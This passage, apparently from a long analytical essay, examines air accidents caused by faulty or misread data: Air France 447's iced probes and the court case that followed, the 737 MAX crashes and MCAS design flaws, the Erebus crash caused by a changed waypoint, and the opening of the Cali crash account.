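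| Altitude and vertical speed | Altitude a few hundred feet low at first, with a brief false descent; good enough to show the climb and the fall |
| Flight director | Absent, or asking for a climb for most of the time it was visible |
| Stall warning | Cut short at first, correct for 54 seconds, then intermittent |
| Pitch, bank and engine thrust | Correct throughout |

The last row is the basis of the rival explanation, that poor handling and training caused the accident. When the BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's stick movements, the aircraft rolled gradually left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. A pilot who had kept the wings level and made few pitch inputs would probably have had valid speeds again in about a minute.

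The order of events also supports this explanation. At about 2 h 11 min 06 s, all three displayed speeds correctly read 185 knots. The stall warning was sounding, and for roughly another half minute the crew had back nearly all the information they had lost, but they did not use it to recover from the stall.

Rosenkrans (2012), in *Time to Reflect*, reports that the BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, said the accident originated with the iced probes but resulted "above all" from the crew losing awareness of the situation. Rosenkrans also writes that the final report did not treat the blockage as a causal factor. That is too strong, because the report's conclusions put the inconsistent airspeeds first in the sequence of events that led to the accident.

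Pitch and thrust were also less helpful than their accuracy suggests. An investigator told the forum that Rosenkrans covered that both looked fine during the stall. The last recorded values show why. The nose was 16° above the horizon, the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots, and its ground speed was 107 knots. It was therefore moving downwards at about 45°. Ignoring wind and the slight bank,

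angle of attack ≈ pitch − flight path angle = 16° − (−45°) = 61°

A pilot could in principle have worked this out from correct instruments, but a nose-up attitude with high thrust looks like a climb, and the cockpit did not display the angle of attack. Angle-of-attack data can also drive a backup speed scale.

The earlier false readings also affected how the pilots interpreted the correct ones. Each airspeed display has an arrow that uses the recent trend to predict the speed ten seconds ahead. When the probes cleared, the indicated speed jumped to its true value, and the arrow registered the jump as acceleration. It could have shown the aircraft speeding up at around the time the stall warning began. Buffet, the shaking of an aircraft close to a stall, was also ambiguous for these pilots because their training had associated it with both stalls and excessive speed, although on the A330 it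 occurs only near the stall. The flying pilot later said, "I have the impression we have speed," pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

At 2 h 12 min 02 s, the monitoring pilot said that they had no valid indications. The airspeed readings were invalid at that moment, but the pilots still had valid readings of attitude, thrust and their rapidly falling altitude. The shared faulty input explains how the emergency began and much of the crew's confusion, but not the sustained pull on the stick. The fault had also largely cleared before the aircraft was beyond recovery. Air France 447 therefore fits the pattern of shared faulty data less well than Aeroperú 603, whose crew never regained a correct pressure reading.

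### Crews who came through

To find out whether the crew's reaction was unusual, the BEA studied 13 earlier cases of false airspeed in cruise on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. The cases involved Air France, TAM, Qatar Airways, Northwest and Air Caraïbes Atlantique. The longest continuous period of false airspeed lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds. In every case, the autopilot disconnected and the flight director bars returned. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe range of speed and angle of attack.

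The crews survived, but the BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure, even the initial actions that pilots are supposed to know by heart. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. Most simply held a cruise attitude, and some descended, which increased their margin above the stall.

The stall warning sounded in nine of the 13 cases. It was technically correct each time, because alternate law, cruise speed and turbulence had together raised the angle of attack past the threshold. Five crews descended after a warning. But in a separate set of 17 crew reports, two of them from the same 13 flights, many pilots said they tended to regard the warning as inconsistent. A 2004 Airbus bulletin listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of false speed or altitude. A pilot who ignored a brief warning in turbulence while holding a normal attitude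 usually came to no harm. On Air France 447 the same disbelief was fatal because the pilot was pulling the nose up.

A TAM A330 came closer to disaster in November 2003. After at least two probes iced over, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose to 13° above the horizon. The stall warning sounded several times. This crew treated it as real and pushed the nose down hard. The handling was rough, with forces on the aircraft swinging between 1.96 *g* and −0.26 *g* over four minutes, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet and the pilots kept control.

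These cases suggest that the Air France pilots could have coped with the data they had. They also suggest that the crew was not unusually bad, because other pilots had skipped the procedure and doubted the warning too. Across the 13 flights, the other 15 crew reports, the TAM flight and Air France 447, crews recovered 29 times and lost one aircraft. That loss rate is far too high for an airline emergency, though a similar failure rate would be reassuring in most human tasks.

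Before 2009, no recorded case of probe blockage had led to the loss of an aircraft, and regulators relied on that record. Airbus classified a sudden fall in several airspeed readings as "major", a category below catastrophic, reasoning that crews were trained in the procedure. In December 2008 it presented 17 cases of temporary probe blockage to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), nine of them from that year, and could not explain the increase. In March 2009 EASA kept the classification and decided not to require new probes. The classification depended on crews responding as trained, but a closer examination of the incidents would have shown that they had not.

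The regulations required the probes to be tested against supercooled water, at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40 °C. But all 13 earlier cases occurred at about 34,000 feet or higher, and 12 of them occurred at temperatures below −40 °C. Airbus's own standard was stricter and included ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition in the clouds. Air France fitted the first of its aircraft with a newer type of probe on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

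Training had also not prepared the pilots for a sudden failure. In Air France's simulator exercise, the three airspeeds drifted together at low altitude without any failure messages, and pilots expected the exercise. The copilots had never practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at cruising altitude. This supports the training explanation, but it places much of the fault outside the cockpit.

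### The French courts

The same dispute about causes was central to the criminal case. The magazine Airways reports that investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019 for lack of evidence, and that the families' appeal led to a trial of Air France and Airbus in 2022–23. The prosecutors argued that a conviction was impossible, and in April 2023 the court acquitted both companies. The court found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

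Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. She believed the companies could have avoided the crash if each had fully understood how serious the failure was.

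The BEA's evidence supports part of that reasoning. If crews repeatedly skip a procedure and doubt a warning, it is foreseeable that the next crew will do the same, and their doing so does not clearly break the link between the companies' omissions and the crash. But "solely" goes further than the BEA, whose list of events includes the pilots' inappropriate inputs and their failure to recognise the stall. The BEA was also not trying to assign blame, so its findings alone could not settle the legal question.

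Both companies said they would take the case to the Cour de Cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters. As Airways explains, that court will decide whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and will not re-examine the facts of the crash. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or send the case back for another trial.

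## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes: one sensor, an unseen control function and a missing alert

On Air France 447, ice disrupted several probes at once. On each of the two Boeing 737 MAX flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019, only one sensor was wrong, and an identical one on the other side of the nose kept working. The first officer's instruments used the working sensor and remained nearly accurate. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, counts 346 deaths in the two crashes and blames design flaws, faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at Boeing and the FAA.

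### A function that trimmed the nose down

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Pilots trim a 737 by tilting the whole stabiliser until the aircraft holds its attitude without any force on the control column. Switches on the control wheel run an electric motor that tilts the stabiliser, and a large trim wheel beside each pilot turns whenever the stabiliser moves. Two cutout switches disconnect the motor's power, after which the pilots have to turn the trim wheel by hand.

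The MAX's larger engines made it handle differently from the previous 737 at high angles of attack. Boeing responded by adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Certification rules did not allow the pitch controls to get lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

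MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. On each flight, one of the two flight control computers ran it, using the angle-of-attack vane on its own side. If the measured angle passed a threshold, the computer tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, at about 0.27° a second and by up to 2.5° at low speed. The pilot could stop or reverse this with the trim switches, but five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS would start again if the measured angle was still too high. A vane that always read high could therefore activate MCAS repeatedly.

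Boeing had also removed a safeguard. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling. Pulling back against the falling nose, as almost any pilot would, no longer stopped the trim.

Before the first crash, neither the flight manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also reports that Boeing rejected an MCAS indicator light.

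### How one false angle spread

On Lion Air 610, the left-hand vane read about 21° too high. It supplied the stall warning computer and the captain's air data unit, and the error reached the pilots in several forms:

| System that used the false angle | What the pilots saw or felt |
|---|---|
| Stall warning | Left stick shaker from lift-off, and a false minimum speed on the captain's display |
| Correction of static pressure | Captain's airspeed 10–15 knots, and altitude 200–500 feet, below the first officer's |
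| Comparison of the two displays | Messages that airspeed and altitude disagreed |
| Adjustment of column forces near a stall | A caution light labelled FEEL DIFF PRESS |
| MCAS, once the flaps were up | Repeated nose-down trim and a heavy column |

The pressure probes were sound. The captain's airspeed and altitude were wrong only because the air data unit used the faulty angle-of-attack reading to correct for airflow past the static ports. The errors were small, but they triggered the disagreement messages, which appear when the two pilots' readings differ by more than 5 knots or 200 feet for five seconds.

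None of these indications referred to the angle of attack. The crew seemed to have an airspeed fault, an altitude fault, an approaching stall and a control problem, with nothing to connect them.

Boeing's requirements called for every MAX to show an AOA DISAGREE message when its two angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes differed by 10° or more for ten seconds. On Lion Air 610, the message would have appeared more than a minute and a half before MCAS first acted. But the software, which another company had written for Boeing, showed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Only about 20% of airlines had chosen that display, and Lion Air was not one of them.

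Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and scheduled the fix for a software update in 2020. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing safety board reached the same conclusion, but the company moved the fix to an earlier date.

### A sensor that passed its own test

Lion Air had fitted the faulty sensor the day before the crash because the previous one had a broken wire. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had overhauled the replacement in 2017. Inside the sensor, two devices called resolvers separately measure the vane's rotation. The shop set and tested them with an instrument that has a "relative" mode, which subtracts a chosen offset from every reading.

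Investigators tried the procedure on another sensor with the instrument in relative mode and an offset of 25°. Both resolvers ended up with the same 25° error, and the sensor passed the manual's tests for return to service. The tests could not reveal the error because they used the same instrument, with the same offset, that had caused it. Comparing the two resolvers would not have revealed it either. Searchers never identified any part of the accident sensor, so investigators could show only that its error might have arisen this way.

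One more check could have caught a misaligned sensor. After fitting the sensor in Denpasar, the engineer had to move its vane to three positions and read the angles from a computer on the aircraft. When investigators did this with a sensor deliberately misaligned by 33°, the error was obvious. The engineer said the test had been satisfactory, but he recorded no values, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish that the sensor had passed.

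### The flight that landed safely

The aircraft first flew with the new sensor that evening, from Denpasar to Jakarta. The captain had spoken to the engineer and knew about the replacement. The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground, and at about 400 feet the captain noticed the airspeed disagreement message. He gave control to the first officer. He then compared both displays with the standby instrument, a check the crew of Birgenair 301 had never completed, and found that his own display was wrong.

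But identifying the bad display did not stop MCAS. While the captain looked down for the emergency handbook, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain then noticed that whenever the first officer stopped trimming, the stabiliser moved nose-down by itself a few seconds later.

After three such movements, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. He later restored the power, saw the nose-down trim return almost at once, and cut the power again. Recognising the problem had taken 3 minutes 40 seconds.

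The crew had stopped MCAS without knowing it existed. In a report to the airline, the captain wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction", and he suspected that the difference in airspeeds was the cause. Speed trim is an older function that routinely moves the stabiliser when a pilot is flying by hand. His explanation was wrong, but the cutout switches stop the motor regardless of what is commanding it.

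The captain continued to Jakarta with the stick shaker active for about 96 minutes. He reported the two disagreement messages and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light in the aircraft's technical log, but did not mention the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. An engineer flushed the left-hand pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft.

The missing alert probably did the most harm here. KNKT reasons that if AOA DISAGREE had appeared, the crew would most likely have written it down. The maintenance task for that message required engineers to check the angle values, while the tasks for airspeed and altitude disagreement called only for a visual inspection of the sensor. Boeing regarded the alert as supplementary because the pilots' procedure for it contained no action. That may be fair for its use in flight, but it overlooks how the alert would have helped the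 engineers who had to find the fault overnight.

### Lion Air 610

The next morning, 29 October 2018, a new crew took off from Jakarta with 189 people aboard. The voice recorder captured no discussion of the previous day's faults. The stick shaker and disagreement messages came back at once, and the captain kept control.

The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude and was told 900 feet. At the time, the captain's display showed 790 feet and the first officer's showed 1,040. As on Aeroperú 603, the controller was reading a figure from the aircraft's own transponder. After rerunning the flight in a simulator, the investigators discussed having controllers answer such requests with "Your aircraft is reporting altitude as ...", to remind pilots where the number comes from.

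The first officer also asked for the speed. Radar had measured a ground speed of 322 knots, independently of the air data. But the two airspeed displays were only 12 knots apart, and wind and altitude can easily make ground speed differ from indicated airspeed by more than that.

MCAS first acted when the flaps came up, about two minutes after lift-off, and ran for about ten seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which kept MCAS inactive for almost three minutes, though there is no evidence that he knew why this helped. The flaps came up a second time without any recorded discussion. For the next five minutes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up, holding the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

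The first officer was working through the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The crew was supposed to compare the airspeed indicators once the aircraft was trimmed and steady, but MCAS prevented the aircraft from reaching that state. Under the checklist, a reading counted as unreliable only if it differed from a value in a table by more than 20 knots. The captain's and first officer's speeds differed by only about 15 knots, so even a completed comparison might not have shown either reading to be unreliable.

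The captain never mentioned how much he was trimming. His success may even have hidden the problem, because the first officer was busy with the checklist while the aircraft stayed near its assigned altitude. When the first officer took over at the captain's request, the trim stood at 5.4 units, where one unit is one degree of stabiliser movement and lower values mean more nose-down. In just under a minute, the automatic trim took off about 5.7 units and the first officer's brief inputs restored about 0.6:

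5.4 − 5.7 + 0.6 = 0.3 units

He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after takeoff, killing everyone aboard.

KNKT also criticises the crew's coordination and notes earlier comments in the first officer's training record about his aircraft handling. Both probably contributed. The previous crew had started with better information and had a third person to watch the flight path.

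### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin and the FAA an emergency directive. In the bulletin, Boeing warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to reverse it with the electric trim and then use the cutout switches. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the official investigation, reports that Ethiopian Airlines had added both documents to its manuals before 10 March 2019, when Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi.

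Ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off, the left-hand vane failed. According to the Aviation Safety Network, its reading rose to 35.7° while the right-hand vane read 14.94°, and the left-hand reading later reached 74.5°. The left stick shaker started. The captain's displayed airspeed fell from 170 to 156 knots, and his flight director bar dropped to 10° below the horizon. The first officer's airspeed, altitude and flight director displays remained correct.

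The voice recording contains no sign that the pilots compared their displays. The BEA, which took part in the investigation, established by calculation and simulation that the airspeed and altitude disagreement messages had appeared on both. Neither pilot mentioned the messages, and the BEA concluded that the crew most probably never saw them. The first officer had only 361 flight hours and seemed overwhelmed once the stick shaker began.

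The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot and succeeded on the third. The false angle had pushed the computed minimum speed above the aircraft's 340-knot maximum, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate toward that minimum. It disconnected after 33 seconds. As the flaps finished retracting, MCAS moved the trim from 4.6 units to 2.1.

The captain pulled with 100 to 125 pounds of force but trimmed back for only two seconds. A second MCAS activation took the trim to 0.4 units. This time he trimmed back for nine seconds, and the crew moved the cutout switches. A third MCAS command then had no effect.

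The pilots had used the right switches, but when they did, the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, well short of its position before MCAS acted. The engines also stayed at take-off thrust, partly because the damaged sensor had stopped the automatic thrust control from reducing it. As speed rose past 340 knots, air loads on the stabiliser made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand in the time available.

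About two and a half minutes after using the switches, both pilots called out "left alpha vane", the name of the faulty sensor. Two brief electric trim inputs then moved the stabiliser slightly, so someone must have restored power to the trim motor. MCAS activated for the fourth time, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

### Where the investigators differed

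The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) lists only one probable cause, repeated MCAS activation triggered by false angle-of-attack readings. According to SKYbrary's summary, the ten contributing factors all concern the aircraft's design, Boeing's assumptions, or the training and information Boeing supplied.

The NTSB agreed that MCAS had started the emergency but believed the crew could have recovered with the existing procedures. It wanted the report to name the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust as another cause, and the airline's failure to prepare its crews as a contributing factor. AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) reports that the French investigators, the BEA, then also called for changes to the report. The BEA put more emphasis on the period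 before MCAS first acted, when the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot although the stall procedure required him to leave it off. It also criticised the airline for distributing the MCAS information through an electronic document system that could not show whether pilots had understood it.

The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian report concluded that electrical problems present since the aircraft's production had made the sensor's heater fail, which led to the false readings. The NTSB and the BEA instead attributed the readings to a collision with a foreign object. The BEA thought a bird was most likely, because the manufacturer's tests had found no other explanation that fitted the data.

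The American and French investigators have the stronger argument about completeness. The list of ten contributing factors should have included the crew leaving take-off thrust on throughout the flight. But it is less clear how much weight the crew's mistakes deserve. Three crews met this fault in airline service, and only the one with an extra pilot in the cockpit survived. The BEA says that crews in a Boeing simulator found it instinctive to trim until the column no longer felt heavy, but crews in a simulator expect a fault.

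### Boeing's three seconds

Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise unwanted trim from the aircraft's movement and the turning trim wheel. Following FAA guidance, it expected them to respond within three seconds. It then expected them to trim away the force on the column and, if necessary, carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure from memory.

| Boeing's expectation | What happened |
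|---|---|
| A response within three seconds | The Lion Air 610 captain pulled back within two seconds, but first used electric trim after ten |
| Prompt recognition | 3 minutes 40 seconds on the flight that landed; never on Lion Air 610 |
| Pilots trim until the column force is gone | The Lion Air 610 first officer and the Ethiopian captain did not |
| Repeated activations are no worse than one | The uncorrected movements added up |

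MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.8° in the first three seconds and by the full 2.5° in a little over nine. The Lion Air captain's quick pull on the column met the three-second expectation in one sense, but it did not stop the stabiliser moving.

Boeing's simulator tests could not have revealed the difficulty. They covered an unwanted MCAS movement of 0.6°, the limit at high speed, but not the 2.5° allowed at low speed. They also moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the false angle-of-attack reading that might cause such a movement, so the test pilots faced unwanted trim without the stick shaker and disagreement messages. Like the analyst in the earlier invented example, Boeing had measured how pilots coped when their instruments were correct.

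The results also affected how closely Boeing examined the design. Because it expected pilots to cope, Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below catastrophic. That rating did not require a detailed failure analysis, which KNKT argues could have identified the reliance on a single vane.

### A good source that did not help against MCAS

Unlike the Aeroperú crew, who had no correct pressure instruments, the MAX crews had a full set on the first officer's side. The captain on the flight from Denpasar showed that pilots could work out which side to trust. But MCAS kept using the faulty vane even when the pilots flew by the correct display.

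The pilots also could not see which vane MCAS was using. The left-hand computer ran MCAS on the first flight after the aircraft was powered up, and the two computers then alternated each flight. In one of KNKT's simulator runs, the vane that MCAS was not using gave the false angle. The stick shaker still activated and the disagreement messages still appeared, but there was no unwanted trim. Two flights could therefore begin with the same alarms, but when the flaps came up, the nose would start to drop on only one of them.

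The pilots also had no clear sign that MCAS was acting. They could see the trim wheel turning, but it turned at the same rate as for ordinary speed trim. That may be why the captain on the Denpasar flight blamed speed trim even after he had watched the movement closely enough to stop it.

These crews therefore had an independent source for airspeed and altitude, but that did not let them check MCAS effectively. They could have done so if the cockpit had displayed the false angle of attack, or if they had known that a function was using it to move the stabiliser. Without that display or knowledge, they had to recognise the effect and cut power to the stabiliser motor before the forces became too great.

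### The redesign

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 with new flight control software. The software compares the readings from the two vanes and, if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the pilots. The left and right readings differed by about 21° on Lion Air 610 and by up to 59° on Ethiopian 302, so MCAS would have stayed off on both flights.

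Two further changes limit the damage if the comparison fails, for example because both vanes have the same error. MCAS can activate only once each time the measured angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can no longer control pitch with the column alone. The AOA DISAGREE alert now works on every MAX, and pilots have to practise MCAS faults in a simulator.

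A faulty angle-of-attack vane can still trigger a false stick-shaker warning and make the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. With only two vanes, the software can detect a difference but cannot identify which vane is wrong. A third would allow it to reject the reading that disagrees with the other two. Later MAX models must therefore have an additional source of angle-of-attack data.

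## Wrong navigation data: Mount Erebus and Cali

On the flights described so far, a sensor or its probe gave a false reading. Two other airliners hit mountains with their sensors working normally, because the crews were wrong about where a waypoint was. A waypoint is a position the aircraft flies towards, stored in the navigation computer as a latitude and longitude. The computer can follow the line to it very precisely, but that doesn't help if the waypoint is not where the pilots think it is.

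### How Air New Zealand 901's route moved

Air New Zealand 901 was a sightseeing flight from Auckland over Antarctica, due to land at Christchurch on the way back. It left on the morning of 28 November 1979 with 257 people aboard. Its waypoint after Cape Hallett was McMurdo, an American research station at the south-western tip of Ross Island. Mount Erebus, a 12,450-foot volcano, stands on the island north of the station. To the west is McMurdo Sound, about 40 miles of flat sea ice, which military aircraft fly down on their way to McMurdo.

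The airline's official route passed almost directly over the volcano, according to *Aircraft Accident Report No. 79-139* (1980), by New Zealand's chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale. But about 14 months before the accident, the airline's staff had entered McMurdo's longitude as 164°48′ E in the ground computer that produced flight plans, apparently through a typing error. That moved the route to the middle of McMurdo Sound.

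Captain Jim Collins and First Officer Greg Cassin attended a briefing 19 days before the flight and saw a printed plan with this longitude. The briefing described a route over Erebus, but its maps showed one to the west. New Zealand's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981), by the judge Peter Mahon, concludes that Collins noted the printed coordinates and plotted them on a map and in his atlas the night before he left. Collins's wife had seen him working with the atlas, a ruler and plotting instruments.

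Meanwhile, the captain of an earlier flight that month had told the airline that the waypoint was a long way from the McMurdo radio beacon. At about 1.40 a.m. on the day of the flight, the airline's navigation staff changed the longitude to 166°58′ E. The difference is 2°10′, or 130 minutes of longitude. A minute of longitude is one nautical mile at the equator and shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, so at 77°53′ S the waypoint moved

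130 × cos 77°53′ ≈ 27 nautical miles

to the east. The aircraft's route now led to Mount Erebus. Nobody told the crew.

The new longitude was close to the official one, so in a sense the staff had corrected an error. The aircraft carried accurate coordinates, but the pilots knew only the old ones.

### Checks that used the same figures

On the morning of the flight, the airline gave the crew a flight plan just printed from the ground computer, and they typed its coordinates into the aircraft's navigation system. Comparing the entries with the printed plan is a good way to catch a typing mistake, but it could not catch this change because the new longitude was already on the printout. A more careful comparison would have made the crew more certain that the route was right.

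To find the change, a pilot had to compare the new plan with an older source, such as the coordinates from the briefing. Only two digits differed. Collins had his briefing papers on the aircraft, so he probably could have made the comparison. Pilots who testified to the New Zealand Royal Commission said he had no reason to, because crews used the same standard coordinates on every Antarctic flight and the airline automatically notified them of any change to a standard route.

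The crew had evidence that the navigation system was working. *DC10 crash blamed on omissions by airline* (The Press, Christchurch, 1981) includes checks at the Balleny Islands and Cape Hallett among the factors Mahon considered. Nobody had moved those waypoints, so reaching them on course showed only that the system could follow a route accurately. It also gave the pilots more reason to trust the next leg, where the route had changed.

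The distance display was no better as a check. The old and new routes both started at Cape Hallett and differed in length by only a few miles, so the displayed distance to McMurdo was consistent with either. Mahon wrote that a schoolboy could have found the aircraft's position by marking that distance on Collins's plotted line, but this method works only if the aircraft is on the line. The system could also show latitude and longitude, which would have put the aircraft about two degrees east of the plotted line. Chippindale criticised the crew for not using this information to check their position against the terrain.

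The crew had one more clue, which did not depend on the waypoint. As the aircraft approached, they had trouble reaching McMurdo by VHF radio, their distance-measuring equipment did not lock on to the station's beacon for any useful period, and the station's radar never detected the aircraft. All three need a clear line of sight, which Ross Island's high ground blocked. The crew would probably have had a clear line of sight on the route down the Sound. Still, radio trouble is common enough that few pilots would take it as a sign of a mountain ahead.

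### A slope that looked like level ice

About 40 miles from McMurdo, Collins took the aircraft off its automatic track and descended through a gap in the cloud in two wide orbits. He then set the navigation system to rejoin the track. The aircraft levelled out at 1,500 feet, below the cloud, and flew towards the mountain at 260 knots.

Passengers' photographs from the last seconds before the crash show that the aircraft was in clear air, not in cloud as investigators had first assumed. They also show dark strips of coastline about 13 miles away on the left and 10 on the right. Yet nobody on the cockpit recording mentions seeing the mountain.

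Mahon's explanation was whiteout, in which light under unbroken cloud reaches the snow from all directions and leaves no shadows to show its shape, so a rising slope can look level. The ice ahead of the aircraft was flat for about six miles, up to a low cliff. Above the cliff, a white slope rose at 13° and grew steeper until it met the cloud. To the pilots, this would have looked like level ice stretching into the distance, as they expected the Sound to look. They probably either couldn't see the dark rock at the foot of the cliff because the aircraft's raised nose hid it, or took it for strips of open water.

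The coastlines also seemed to fit. The crew were looking at Cape Tennyson and Cape Bird, on either side of a bay below Erebus, but apparently took them for Cape Royds and Cape Bernacchi, on either side of the Sound. A view from the window is normally a strong check on a navigation computer, because the computer cannot alter it. Here the view was still independent of the computer, but it showed little more than a white surface between two distant strips of rock. That could have been many places in Antarctica, and the pilots already expected to see the Sound.

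A helicopter crew's report is good evidence for the illusion. According to the Office of Air Accidents Investigation, the crew landed 10 km from the site a little over an hour after the crash and could not see that the ground to the south rose, or tell snow from cloud. McMurdo had told Air New Zealand 901 that visibility was 40 miles. That may well have been true of dark objects, but it did not mean the pilots could see the shape of a white slope. McMurdo used separate terms, "surface definition" and "horizon definition", for how clearly the snow and the horizon stood out, but the airline's briefing did not explain them.

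The ground proximity warning sounded 6½ seconds before impact. Collins called for full power, but the aircraft hit the slope at 1,467 feet, killing everyone aboard.

### Chippindale, Mahon and the courts

Chippindale gave the probable cause as the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area of poor surface and horizon definition when the crew were not certain of their position, and the crew's failure to detect the rising ground. According to the New Zealand history site NZHistory, he later explained that by probable cause he meant "the last thing that made the accident inevitable". He also listed the misleading briefing and the change of route among the earlier factors.

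His best argument is that the minimum altitude was an independent protection against navigation errors. The briefing set a minimum of 16,000 feet until the aircraft had passed over McMurdo. Pilots could descend below that, to 6,000 feet, only in good visibility and in an area that kept them away from Erebus. At 16,000 feet the aircraft would have cleared the summit by 3,550 feet, whichever longitude was in the computer. Searchers of the cockpit wreckage found a copy of a briefing note that gave the 6,000-foot limit.

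Mahon replied that the limits existed only on paper. He found that the airline's Antarctic flights after the first two had disregarded them, and that its briefing officers had told captains they could descend to any height the American controllers approved. The controllers had offered Collins 1,500 feet. Chippindale's own report gives this some support. It records that six days before the accident, New Zealand's regulator passed on to the airline American reports of civil aircraft flying 1,000 feet above the ground in Antarctica.

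They also disagreed about what the crew believed. Chippindale thought the two flight engineers had voiced growing alarm. Mahon took expert advice on the poor-quality recording and decided that some of the most damaging remarks in the transcript had never been made. One of these remarks was addressed to "Bert", but nobody of that name was on the flight deck. The pilots' own words were clear on the tape, and Mahon heard no doubt in them about the aircraft's position.

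Mahon had the better case on this point. Collins chose to put the aircraft back on its automatic track at low altitude, which makes sense only if he thought the track was safe. Chippindale wrote that he had found no evidence that the earlier longitude had misled the crew, but that finding is hard to reconcile with what Collins did. erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report*, a page sympathetic to Mahon, specifically criticizes the finding.

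But Mahon went further and cleared the crew completely, calling the unannounced change of coordinates the dominant cause. The change explains why Collins thought it was safe to descend, but the 27-mile error killed everyone aboard only because the aircraft was also far below 16,000 feet. According to NZHistory, Gordon Vette, an Air New Zealand captain who did his own investigation, told the inquiry that the crew's expectations after the briefing, the whiteout and the new coordinates together caused the crash. His explanation fits the evidence better than either official verdict.

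Mahon had also accused airline staff of an organised attempt to deceive his inquiry, and had ordered the airline to pay some of its costs. In 1981 the Court of Appeal of New Zealand set aside the costs order. Mahon appealed to the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, which ruled against him in 1983 because he had not given the people he accused a fair chance to answer. The judges nevertheless praised his "brilliant and painstaking investigative work", according to NZHistory's *Erebus disaster*. Both courts reviewed only certain aspects of his report and did not retry the cause of the crash. His finding on the cause therefore stands beside Chippindale's, and people in New Zealand still argue over which is right.

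### Cali: a runway change with five minutes left

American Airlines 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali, Colombia, on the clear, moonless night of 20 December 1995. It was about two hours late, with 163 people aboard. The airport is in a long valley between mountains that rise to 14,000 feet, and the controller had no radar.

The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, traces the trouble to a misunderstood instruction. The controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a radio beacon north of the airport. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered the direct route in the flight management computer, which removed every intermediate waypoint, including Tulua, from the pilots' map display. Boeing had developed software that kept those waypoints visible, but this aircraft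 did not have it.

At 21:36:31, less than five minutes before the crash, the controller offered a different runway. The crew had planned to fly past the airport and turn back to land, and the new runway would let them go straight in. They agreed in a four-second exchange, although the first officer said they would "have to scramble to get down". The captain had been trying to save time, apparently because the delay was cutting into the cabin crew's rest. The pilots now had to find and study new charts, reprogram the computer and lose height much sooner. The first officer extended the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend faster.

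### One letter for two beacons

To simplify the approach, the captain asked to fly directly to Rozo, a beacon close to the runway. The paper chart labelled it "R", so one of the pilots typed that letter into the computer.

Colombia had given the same letter to Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá, and both broadcast on the same frequency. Jeppesen, the company that supplied both the charts and the navigation database, followed an industry standard under which two beacons in one country could not share an identifier in the database. It entered the beacons for larger airports first, so Romeo became R. When Jeppesen came to Rozo, the letter was taken, and the standard allowed it to use the beacon's full name instead. Other points on the same approach also had different labels:

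| Place | Label on paper | Label in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Rozo beacon, near Cali's runway | R | ROZO |
| Romeo beacon, Bogotá | R | R |
| Point 21 miles from the Cali beacon | D-21 | CF19 |
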